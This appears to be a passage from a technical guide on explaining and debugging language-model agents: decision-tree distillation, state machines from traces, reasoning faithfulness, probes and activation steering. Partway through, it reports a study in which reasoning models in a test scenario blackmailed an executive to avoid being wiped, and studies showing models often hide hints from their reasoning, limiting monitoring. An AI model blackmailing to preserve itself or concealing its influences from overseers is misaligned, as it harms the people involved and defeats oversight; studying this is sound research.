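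Their method, VIPER, keeps DAgger's loop but gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action is costly. V(s) is the total future reward expected from situation s if the original policy carries on, and Q(s, a), as in HIGHLIGHTS, is the reward expected if it takes action a first. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the cost of the worst available action. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from all the records, with probabilities proportional to these weights. In the video game Pong, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away, but it can lose a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. If the worst move costs 0.02 points in the first situation and 1 point in the second, the second turns up 50 times as often in the sample. At the end, the program keeps the tree that does best in validation.

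When a training method produces probabilities for actions but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use Q(s, a) = log π(a | s). If the original policy gives three moves the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and V is the score of its most probable move, the weight is log 0.90 − log 0.01, or about 4.5. If all three moves are equally likely, the weight is 0. The weight measures how strongly the policy avoids an action, which is only a rough guide to how much worse the outcome would be if the agent took it.

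VIPER's trees matched the original's score on three simple tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score (maximum) | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, from positions and speeds instead of pixels | 769 | 21 (21) | How far five situations can change before the action does |
| A simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 (250) | The paddle never misses the ball |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (200) | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a linear approximation of the physics |

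DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running animal, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the original network. The researchers don't report verifying that tree.

### What a fidelity figure leaves out

Rare disagreements between the tree and the agent add up over a long run. If they agree on 97% of steps and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all of the first 50 steps is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%.

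Errors usually aren't independent, and this can make the figure much better or worse. If all the disagreements fall in a tenth of the runs, the tree copies the other 90% perfectly. But only one of the refund agent's 11 steps per run is the payment. If a third of the returns are late, payments on late returns make up about 3% of all decisions, so a tree could get every one of them wrong and still have a fidelity of 97%. Engineers should therefore measure fidelity separately for the decisions they care about.

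A tree can also earn a high reward without behaving like the agent it summarises. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees to ten trained networks. In one version of a spacecraft-landing game, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. A tree that plays so much better than the network is a poor guide to the network's mistakes.

Randomness in a language agent's choices also limits fidelity. If the agent opens page 112 in 80% of cases with a given history and page 340 in the rest, a tree that always picks the same page for that history can agree with it at most 80% of the time. Two runs of the agent itself would agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A fidelity of 75% may therefore be close to the best possible for this decision but poor for one the agent makes more consistently.

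### Why a proof about the tree is not a proof about the network

Verifying a policy means proving that it has some property in every situation within a stated range. This is relatively easy for a tree, because each path from the first question to an action is a short list of conditions. For the simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree and the rules of the game as one set of equations and inequalities, and had a solver search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss.

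The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, even though the tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. The researchers found two repairs, adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, and proved that with either one the tree never loses.

The original network did not make this mistake, so an engineer who took the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly concluded that it did. The network could just as well have had a fault that the tree lacked. The researchers point out that they can't tell whether the network has other faults, and a proof about the repaired tree doesn't help them find out.

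In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied simulated drones that send each other messages while they search for targets on a grid. They fitted a decision tree to each drone's network, with an average fidelity of 97.9%, and translated the trees into a program that calculates the probabilities of events. For a team of five drones, 16 of the 18 required properties held. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

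How much does this prove about the networks? A network can only cause a collision that its tree avoids if the two disagree at some step. With a disagreement rate of ε per step and H steps in a run,

P(collision with the network) ≤ P(collision with the tree) + Hε.

Here ε is 0.021 and H is 200, so Hε = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The right-hand side would stay below 1% only if the tree and the network disagreed on at most 0.0035% of steps.

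The researchers therefore also ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the figure for the trees. The agreement was worse for the probability of reaching all three targets, which was 44% for the trees and 48% for the networks. These simulations are good evidence that collisions are rare when the drones start from random positions, and that evidence doesn't depend on the trees. The trees add a list of conditions that an engineer can search, for example for the circumstances in which a drone flies towards another one.

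### Getting a large tree down to a readable size

Each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, and reaching an action takes up to 15 tests. An engineer can follow a single decision through the tree but can't read the whole thing.

One solution is to read only the path that led to the decision in question. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a tree with DAgger, convert the path for one decision into text and ask a language model to explain the action. They tried this on agents in a search-and-rescue game, some of which cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first.

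The most telling cases were those where both kinds of agent would make the same move. When the agent was an explorer, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of these cases if it had the path. It was never right when it had examples of the agent's past moves instead, or no information about its behaviour. It assumed the agent was trying to rescue people as quickly as possible, because that would have been sensible. A judge that reads an agent's transcript could easily make the same kind of assumption.

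The researchers then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move. People did much better with explanations based on the tree than with explanations based on past moves, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. Yet they did not prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on past moves. Some liked an explanation even though they recognised that it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. They also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. So whether readers find an explanation helpful is a poor test of whether it is right.

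These agents followed hand-written rules, which suit a decision tree particularly well, so the results would probably be worse for a trained network. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation is not guaranteed to reflect how the agent really decides.

Another solution is to prune the tree. Ringer and Tokic compare three ways to do this. Two of them cut the tree at a fixed depth or stop splitting groups in which nearly all rows have the same action. Their own method counts how often each node is used and works like this:

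1. Run the tree and find the least-used nodes.
2. Remove a batch of them and run the tree again.
3. If the reward drops too far, put the batch back, split it in half and try each half separately.
4. Merge any two neighbouring branches that end in the same action, and start again.

In another version of the landing game, this pruning reduced a tree from 1,024 final branches to 32, while the average reward fell from 237 to 206, compared with 262 for the network. The exact figures don't mean much, because rewards varied a lot between episodes (standard deviations of about 90 to 165) and some trees of intermediate size did worse than the small ones. On two walking and running tasks, even the unpruned trees earned only about half of the network's reward.

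Pruning by reward can remove the branch that explains a failure. A branch for an unusual kind of order may rarely be used and have little effect on the average reward, but it could be the one that explains the overpayments. An engineer debugging failures should check both the reward and the tree's fidelity on the failed runs after each cut. Fewer branches also may not make a tree easier to understand. Ringer and Tokic note that a larger tree with clear questions may be more readable than a smaller one, though they haven't tested this with users.

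### When the state is text

All these trees test numbers or simple facts, such as the position of a ball. A language agent's state is its whole history, which may be thousands of words long, so someone has to decide which facts in the text will count as features before fitting a tree.

This choice can matter more than the algorithm. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had a fidelity of only 78% when they used the drones' raw observations. Adding features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it to 98%. For the choice of page at step 3 of the refund run, useful features might be:

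- the number of versions of the policy in the search results
- whether the newest version comes first
- whether the results show dates
- whether the customer has quoted a rule

Ordinary code can extract the first three from a complete log. A language model may have to label the fourth, and any mistakes it makes will end up in the tree.

Features must also come from before the decision. Just before paying, the refund agent wrote, "The item qualifies for a full refund." A feature based on that sentence would predict the payment almost perfectly, but only because the sentence restates the decision. The engineer also has to group the possible actions, because a language model can word the same reply in many ways.

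DAgger and VIPER are also harder to use here. For DAgger, the engineer needs a copy of the shop in which the tree can act, and has to call the agent's model to relabel every new history. With only old logs, the engineer can fit a tree but can't relabel anything. VIPER's weights have the same problem as the HIGHLIGHTS score. The worst action is about equally bad at nearly every step, so the weights barely differ.

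### State machines from tool calls

You can avoid most of these choices by ignoring the text and keeping only the sequence of tool calls. A state machine consists of states and arrows that show which states can follow each one. Unlike the graphs of single runs in an earlier section, it combines many runs into one model.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build such machines in four steps. Take two runs of a refund agent:

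```
run 1   search, open_page, check, refund
run 2   search, open_page, search, open_page, check, refund
```

1. A set of rules turns each message into a short label for an activity, such as the name of the tool.
2. The program puts all the runs into a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels are the same. Here they separate after the first `open_page`.
3. It merges all nodes with the same last activity, so every `search` becomes one state.
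4. It removes any arrow that it has seen only once, unless that is the only way out of a state.

After the third step, the machine looks like this:

```
start ──> search ──> open_page ──> check ──> refund
            ^            │
            └────────────┘
```

The state machine always has one state per activity, plus the start. With only two runs, the fourth step would delete the arrow back from `open_page` to `search`, since it occurred once. Deleting rare arrows makes typical behaviour easier to see, but someone debugging an agent should keep them because they may be looking for a rare event.

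Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public collections of runs, including coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, and customer service. The collections had between 184 and 8,337 runs each, and the machines had 7 to 43 states. On new runs, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. They rejected nearly all runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so they don't accept just any sequence of steps.

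The machines predict the next activity quite well, but a simple table of how often each activity follows each other one does equally well, because the machine is essentially a drawing of that table. Knowing only how common each activity is leaves an average of 2.44 bits of uncertainty about the next one across five collections. The machines reduce this to 0.93 bits, which is like narrowing five or six equally likely activities to two.

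Checking whether a run fits the state machine predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. In the refund run, for example, an agent that opens the old page follows the same arrows as one that opens the new page.

To predict failures, the researchers trained a classifier on further features, such as how often a run visits each state, how long the messages in that state are and how surprising the run's transitions are. Its AUROC reached 0.94 for customer service in telecom and 0.80 for SWE-agent, a coding agent. These figures are for complete runs, and predicting failure during a run is harder. A simple monitor for SWE-agent raised alarms about a third of the way through the run, and 85.9% of them were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise and would have had a slightly higher F1 score (0.914 instead of 0.904).

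The same machine could follow the customer-service runs of four different language models. Cho and colleagues see this as evidence that the scaffold and the task shape the order of activities more than the model does. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because they built the machine from runs of all four models. But a machine built from one model's runs could still follow 96% to 99% of the steps in another's on average, so the conclusion is probably right for these tasks. If so, the arrows alone won't reveal much about a fault in the model.

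The state of this kind of machine depends only on the last activity. Even if the engineer uses separate labels for opening the old policy and the current one, both kinds of run are in the state `check` as soon as the agent checks the customer's identity. The machine then gives them the same chance of ending in a full refund, so it can't connect the policy opened at step 3 with the refund at step 9.

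Alergia, an older algorithm, also starts from a prefix tree, but it merges two nodes only if what happens after them is statistically similar. If the agent pays a full refund in 60% of runs after a check that follows the old policy, and in 20% after a check that follows the current one, Alergia can keep two separate `check` states. Detecting such a difference takes a lot of data. With ten runs of each kind, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 6 full refunds against 2 about one time in six.

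*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) combines Alergia with labels written by a language model. (It is unrelated to the Atlas viewer for research runs that Suh and colleagues built.) The language model proposes categories for the actions and observations in all the runs, merges categories that mean the same thing, and then assigns every step to one of them. Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each arrow.

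The researchers tested this on an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. On one computer, a single command reveals that the user can run anything with full administrator rights. The chain shows that the agent used this immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. An engineer couldn't learn this from one successful run. The researchers acknowledge that the chain doesn't explain why the agent keeps exploring.

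Chains of 57 and 41 states were too large to read, so the researchers reduced each to 7 states. For the first, they kept only the shortest paths to success. For the second, they dropped unlikely transitions and merged states that lead back to one another. The merging partly hid an important step, reading a certain file, in a group of exploratory actions. The researchers plan user studies but haven't yet tested whether people understand these models.

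One experiment tested whether the chains contain useful information. A small language model broke into the computers in 1 of 60 attempts on its own and in 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one action at a time. The chains came from runs on the same 12 computers, and the program also warned the model about repetition and dead ends, so the chain's structure alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain also isn't evidence that the chain describes the first agent accurately, because an inaccurate chain can still produce useful suggestions.

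### Replacing the agent with a readable tree

Fidelity is not a problem if the tree itself makes the decisions. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a policy as a program of if-then rules. One part of the program predicts what a partner will do next, and the other picks an action in response. The policy plays Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players prepare meals together.

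The program plays some games and records what happened. A language model then looks for a rule that caused trouble and rewrites it. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. Afterwards, the program plays without calling a language model at each step, which reduced the delay during play by 97%. Its average reward was 35% above the average of the methods it was compared with. Its lead over the best of them was often small, for example 182 to 176 in one kitchen, and in one role in another kitchen it scored 36 while the best method scored 61.

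When the tree itself chooses the moves, an engineer can find the rule responsible for a bad move and change it, and a proof about the rules applies to the system that acts. Some parts remain outside the tree, such as the code that turns the game state into the facts the rules use. The tree also doesn't explain how the language model would have played.

Imitating a complicated policy may not be the best way to get a good small tree. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show that a small tree trained this way uses some of its few questions on situations it will never reach itself. They instead search directly for the tree with the highest reward. With seven questions, such trees came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 test problems. The method needs a complete description of the problem, including the probability of every outcome,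 so it only works for small problems.

Nobody can write down a customer conversation in that form, but the shop could replace just the decision that went wrong:

```
Did the customer return the item within 30 days?
├─ yes: refund the full price
└─ no:  refund half the price
```

The refund tool could apply this rule using the delivery date from the shop's database, so the agent would no longer choose the amount. The language model would still talk to the customer, find the order and decide whether the item's condition allows a refund. If the model looked up the wrong order, the tool would calculate the refund for that order instead.

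## Checking the agent's stated reasons against its internal activations

Just before the refund agent opened the outdated policy at step 3, it wrote, "The returns policy is the first result." This suggests that the agent opened the page because it was listed first, but the statement may be plausible without being the real reason. An engineer can test it by changing the text and checking whether the action changes, or by examining the model's activations.

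### Reasoning before an action and explanations after it

Reasoning that the model writes before a tool call is part of its input when it writes the call. If r stands for the reasoning text, the agent's policy is

π(a | h) = Σᵣ p(r | h) × p(a | h, r),

a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written. The text can influence the action, but it doesn't have to. If p(a | h, r) is about the same for every r, the reasoning made no difference.

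If someone later asks the model why it opened page 112, the explanation it gives can't have influenced the choice. The explanation is a hypothesis, and its value depends on what it predicts. For example, "I opened it because it came first" predicts that the agent will choose the other result if the two swap places.

Reasoning written before the action shows a little more. If the text at step 3 had included "page 112 is from March 2024", we would know that the model had picked up the date before it acted. That still wouldn't prove that the date affected the choice, or that the text mentioned everything that did.

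Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations only by such predictions. In their system, one language model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and samples new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function with parameters named `max` and `min` and got the range of its results wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this error in 1 of 30. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions included the rule "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

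Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved at this, even on prompts from a source not in the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A free-form answer to "why did you do that?" is therefore most useful as a suggestion for which edit to try.

### What the reasoning text leaves out

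Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it presents the considerations the model relied on. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that testing the whole text can show that the text omits an influence from the prompt, but not how much the answer depended on each sentence.

The early evidence came mostly from hints planted in questions. A researcher adds a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a question, finds the cases where this changes the model's answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran these tests with six kinds of hint. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases, and reinforcement learning on outcomes raised this rate at first but it soon levelled off. The Anthropic researchers concluded that monitoring the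 reasoning can catch bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

Those tests used 2025 models and questions with a single answer, so the percentage may not apply to an agent today. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Picking one of two search results takes very little reasoning, so the agent could easily have made its choice before it wrote the sentence at step 3.

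The simplest test of whether an agent's stated reasoning affects its actions is to delete or garble the reasoning and count how often the action changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this count greatly overstates how much the model depends on its reasoning, because breaking the expected format changes behaviour by itself. A fairer test, which compares part of the real reasoning with neutral filler, still showed a modest but statistically reliable dependence. For example, if the refund agent changed its choice of page in 30% of cases when filler replaced its reasoning, but in 22% when filler replaced text that had no bearing on the choice, only the eight-point difference would be evidence that the content of the reasoning mattered.

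Deleting reasoning text tests whether the model needs it to choose the same action. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors to test whether the model follows wrong reasoning. The two tests can give different results, because a model could open page 112 without any reasoning but open page 340 if an inserted error named that page.

Newer models have this problem too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that people are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. It calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning.

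### Resampling a single sentence

Replaying a run from a given step tests an action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to single sentences of the reasoning within a step. They keep everything before a sentence, have the model continue from there 100 times, and compare the outcomes.

If q(k) is the share of continuations that end in outcome k when the original sentence is present, and p(k) is the share when the model wrote something different in its place, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

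D = Σₖ p(k) log(p(k) / q(k)).

D is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the refund agent opens page 112 in 80% of continuations that contain "The returns policy is the first result" and in 30% of those that don't. With natural logarithms, D is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

A model often restates the idea from a removed sentence, which hides that sentence's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea stops coming back, and call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They calculate D only from continuations in which nothing similar appears later.

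They applied this to a test scenario in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning texts that had led to blackmail. Many contained sentences in which the model put its own survival first. These sentences had almost no effect, though most readers would take them for the motive. They disappeared after one to four attempts, and their D was between 0.001 and 0.003, which for a choice between two equally likely actions is a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as sending a message that threatened to expose the affair, had a larger effect.

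Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a part, since such a tendency could exist in the activations without depending on these sentences. The finding also comes from only one scenario. Still, it is a clear reason not to assume that the most striking sentence in a transcript caused the agent's behaviour.

The method also shows that handwritten edits can be misleading. When the researchers inserted their own sentences, for example to express doubt about the plan, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and some stopped the blackmail altogether. So if an engineer types "I should compare the dates" into the agent's reasoning and sees no change, comparing the dates might still have helped.

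A third experiment tested how an unmentioned hint influences a model's reasoning. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model 40 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often when it had a hint.

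So a hidden influence may not produce any false statements in the agent's reasoning. If the order of the search results biased the refund agent, its reasoning might contain only true sentences about page 112, and the only sign of the bias would be that it rarely considered page 340. A reader could notice that by comparing many samples, but not from a single transcript.

### Reading and changing activations

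For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations. The layer adds its results to a running list, called the residual stream, and passes the updated list to the next layer. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and its residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token. The model uses the list from the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations h and convert it into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and test the probe on others.

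Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. Researchers, often using a language model, then guess a name for each feature, such as "passwords and logins", from the texts that activate it most.

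Reading activations reveals only correlations. To find out whether something in them affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and let the model continue running. In ablation, they remove a component or feature, for instance by setting it to zero. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second. If the second run now ends like the first, the copied activations contained the information that made the two runs end differently.

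### Signals that a probe can read before a tool call

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) read the activations of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, just before each action in recorded tool-use runs. They converted the activations into sparse features and fitted one probe to predict whether the step required a tool and another to predict how risky the next call was.

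The tool-need probe was right in 75% of cases for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, compared with about 51% for always giving the more common answer. The risk probe was right in 90% and 89% of cases, only slightly more than the 89% and 87% for always answering "low", since most calls were low-risk. The probe was still of some use, because it identified 49 of GPT-OSS's 69 high-risk calls.

In a replay of GPT-OSS's runs, the model skipped 34% of the tool calls it needed to make. The tool-need probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions, close to the share it flags among all steps that need a tool. The probe seems to detect that a tool is needed, not that the model is about to skip it, so a monitor has to compare the probe's reading with what the model then does. The probe also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

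All this evidence is correlational. Tatsat and Shater ablated features, but they passed the altered features only to the probe, not back to the model. Removing the ten most important features reversed the probe's prediction on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS. This shows what the probe relies on, but they say it doesn't show what controls the model's tool calls. The top features for tool need had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe the topic of the conversation more than a decision. Probes on the raw activations predicted better on held-out runs, so the features' advantage is that people can inspect them.

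Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied the links between tool calls. They ran Qwen3-32B on simulated retail customer service and counted two calls as linked if text from the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments. They then fitted a probe to the activations at both calls to predict which of 1,129 pairs were linked.

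| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Shared text, tool names and position | 0.830 |
| Tool names and position | 0.823 |
| Position of the two calls in the run | 0.792 |
| Activations, but trained on shuffled labels (average) | 0.491 |

The middle rows show that knowing where the calls come in the run is enough to get most of the 0.869 score, so comparing it with 0.5 would overstate what the activations contribute. Their remaining advantage of 0.04 to 0.08 is small but statistically clear, and it also appeared on two other benchmarks where agents chain several calls together.

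Sun and Kazakov then patched activations from one run into another run that differed in a single link. The probe's reading at a later call shifted slightly, but the model's next tool call did not change in any of the 80 pairs. The result was the same with Llama-3.3-70B. A probe can read the links, and information about them travels through the model, but nobody has shown that they guide its actions. The definition also misses the link between page 112 and the refund, as exact matching in a dataflow graph does.

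### A direction that controls whether the model calls a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) changed what a model does. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function, but answers in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The first token of its response shows which it will do, because every tool call opens with a special marker.

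Patching showed that the difference passes through the activations at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt. When the researchers copied these from a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, the model began a tool call every time. They then averaged the difference over 300 pairs:

μ = average of (h for the "write" prompt − h for the "discuss" prompt).

Adding this one vector to the activations should produce tool calls, and subtracting it should prevent them.

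| Test | Calls prevented by subtracting μ | Text replies turned into calls by adding μ |
|---|---|---|
| New coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long customer-service runs in telecom | 37% | 70% |
| The same telecom runs, with a random vector of equal length | 1.5% | 0% |

For the second row, the researchers rescaled the vector for each kind of task. The experiment is an intervention, and the random vector rules out that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The third row is the best guide to real agents, whose prompts contain thousands of tokens and dozens of tools. The researchers chose the coding pairs because changing one verb reversed the decision, which helps to explain the perfect scores there.

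They also found that the tendency to call tools comes from the part of the scaffold prompt that specifies the format of a tool call. With the full prompt and a neutral verb, the probability of a tool call was 0.85. It fell almost to zero when they removed the format instructions, and was close to 1 when they kept only those instructions, even for requests to discuss something. Verbs like "discuss" activate features that suppress this tendency. An engineer whose agent calls tools too often could therefore start by testing the format instructions, which doesn't require access to activations.

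Gong and colleagues studied only whether the model calls a tool, not which tool it calls or with what arguments. At step 3, the refund agent was right to call `open_page` but gave the wrong page number, so the vector μ would not help explain the error.

### Information that the model has but doesn't use

The refund agent's mistake may be closer to one that Luo, Pan and colleagues describe in *Represented but Not Used* (2026). They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid with hidden obstacles and in a simulated web shop. For each decision, they worked out which available action was better. In the grid, this was the move with the shortest remaining path on the part of the map seen so far. In the shop, they let the agent continue 40 times after clicking on each product and compared the average rewards. They then fitted probes to predict the better action from the activations.

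| Share of decisions | Grid | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong, probe right | 34% to 58% | 40% to 44% |
| Agent right, probe wrong | 0.1% to 1.8% | 8% to 13% |

The agents often chose the worse action although their activations contained enough information to pick the better one. This evidence is correlational. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so, like any probe, it may combine pieces of information that the model itself never put together. In the grid, the probe did well even where the agent had to take a detour and simple distance was misleading, which makes it more likely that the model had worked out the path itself.

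They also tried to change the agent's choices by editing its activations. Pushing the activations in the direction that raises the probe's score for the better action had little consistent effect on what the agent chose. A probe can read a property from a direction that has little effect on the rest of the model. Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns from examples how the activations normally change when one action becomes better than another, and adds that change. It influenced choices more reliably, especially in later layers.

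Using it throughout a run raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's from 59% to 68%. In the web shop, the larger model's average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.45, while the other two models gained 0.03 to 0.04. These gains are good evidence that the agents' choices left useful information unused, but they don't prove that this originally caused each mistake, since the added change might help for other reasons.

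### A probe for "this document is outdated"

Suppose the shop's agent runs on an open-weight model, and an engineer wants to know whether the model's activations at step 3 encoded the fact that page 112 was outdated. The engineer could collect 1,000 histories in which the search returned two versions of a policy, and swap the dates in half of them so that the outdated version comes first in 500 and second in the other 500. The engineer would then train a probe on the activations at the last token before the model starts to write, to predict whether the first result is outdated, and test it on policies that were not in the training set.

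Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time and also gives the right answer for the failed run. The dates then reached the model, which a complete log could have shown with much less work. The probe also provides evidence that the model processed the dates far enough for their order to be read from its activations.

A successful linear probe wouldn't show that the model had judged the page to be outdated. If the activations hold the two dates separately, the probe can subtract one from the other, even if the model never compared them. The probe might also have learned to recognise old years, which the engineer could check by testing it on a policy from 2024 that is still in force.

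Detecting the information with a probe also wouldn't show that it affected the agent's choice. Suppose the probe detects the outdated page in 94% of the histories where the agent goes on to open it, and in 95% of those where the agent opens the current one. Something else then separates the good choices from the bad ones. And if the engineer reruns step 3 from the same history, the activations at the probed token are the same each time, apart from rounding, whichever page the agent then picks, so a reading taken there can't explain why one sample went wrong and another didn't.

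If the probe fails, the engineer learns less, because the information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

To find out whether the agent uses the information, the engineer has to change it, and should start with the text. If swapping the dates on the two pages doesn't change how often the agent opens the first one, the dates have no noticeable effect on the choice, regardless of the probe's output. The engineer could then use Gong and colleagues' method, which averages the activations over histories where the first result is outdated, subtracts the average over histories where it is current, and adds the difference to the activations in the failed run. If the agent now opens page 112 in 30% of samples instead of 80%, while adding a random vector of the same length changes nothing, then strengthening this signal can correct the choice. If adding the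 difference has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because Luo and colleagues' first intervention also did little, but a different one worked.

The result could affect which fix to try. If the activations contain the dates but the model doesn't use them, displaying the dates more prominently may not help much, and having the tool reject outdated pages would be safer. If the activations show no sign of the dates, clearer search results are worth trying first.

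### Hosted models

Most of this is impossible with a hosted model, because the vendor returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. If the vendor returns only summaries of the reasoning, even resampling a sentence is impossible, because that requires the full reasoning and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it.

An engineer could feed the hosted agent's transcript to an open-weight model and read that model's activations instead. This might show that a model can pick up the dates from these search results, but it wouldn't show that the shop's model did so.

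General patterns seem to carry over between open-weight models better than the details do. Gong and colleagues tested seven models from three families and found a vector that controls tool calls in each. But they had to compute the vector separately for each model, at layer 24 in Qwen3-8B and layer 34 in Qwen3-14B, and its strength varied. On new kinds of task, it controlled at least 88% of decisions in six of the models but only 43% in Granite-3.3-8B. Tatsat and Shater warn that features may also change between versions of the same model. The largest model in any of these tool studies has 70 billion parameters, and Sun and Kazakov note that nobody has tested their result on closed frontier models. Developers can probably reuse the methods and warnings from these studies, but not the probes or accuracy figures.

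The loss may be smaller than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading activations helps to predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of two open-weight models, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The readings often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for the one tool where the researchers counted, the readings identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

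The same kinds of tool have helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they may be better at finding hidden tendencies than at explaining ordinary mistakes. The test also excluded patching and other interventions. To answer the question at step 3, though, an engineer using a hosted model can edit the search results and sample the choice again. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on a complete investigation of this kind, with several edits.

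## Tracing a repeated mistake back to training

Swapping the search results can show that the refund agent tends to open whichever policy comes first, but not where that tendency came from. To find out, an engineer needs earlier versions of the model and its training records, which usually only the developer has.

### Telling a habit from a one-off error

An engineer can begin by rerunning the task to see how often the mistake recurs. One overpayment in 20 runs may be a rare slip, since the 95% interval for its rate is about 1% to 24%, but 16 in 20 is a consistent pattern, at least on this task. Some mistakes recur on only one kind of task. For example, Pan and colleagues saw loops in most of their SymPy runs but in none of their Astropy runs.

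The next step is to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's wording, the product and the price. If the agent overpays only when the customer writes "full refund", the mistake is narrow and changing the prompt may be enough to fix it. If it overpays regardless of the wording, the cause is more general.

A consistent error can still come from the scaffold or the shop's data. To test whether training produced it, the developer can give the same saved inputs to several checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters from different points in training. Suppose each checkpoint chooses a page at step 3 in 100 saved histories that list the older policy first:

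| Checkpoint | Opens the older policy |
|---|---|
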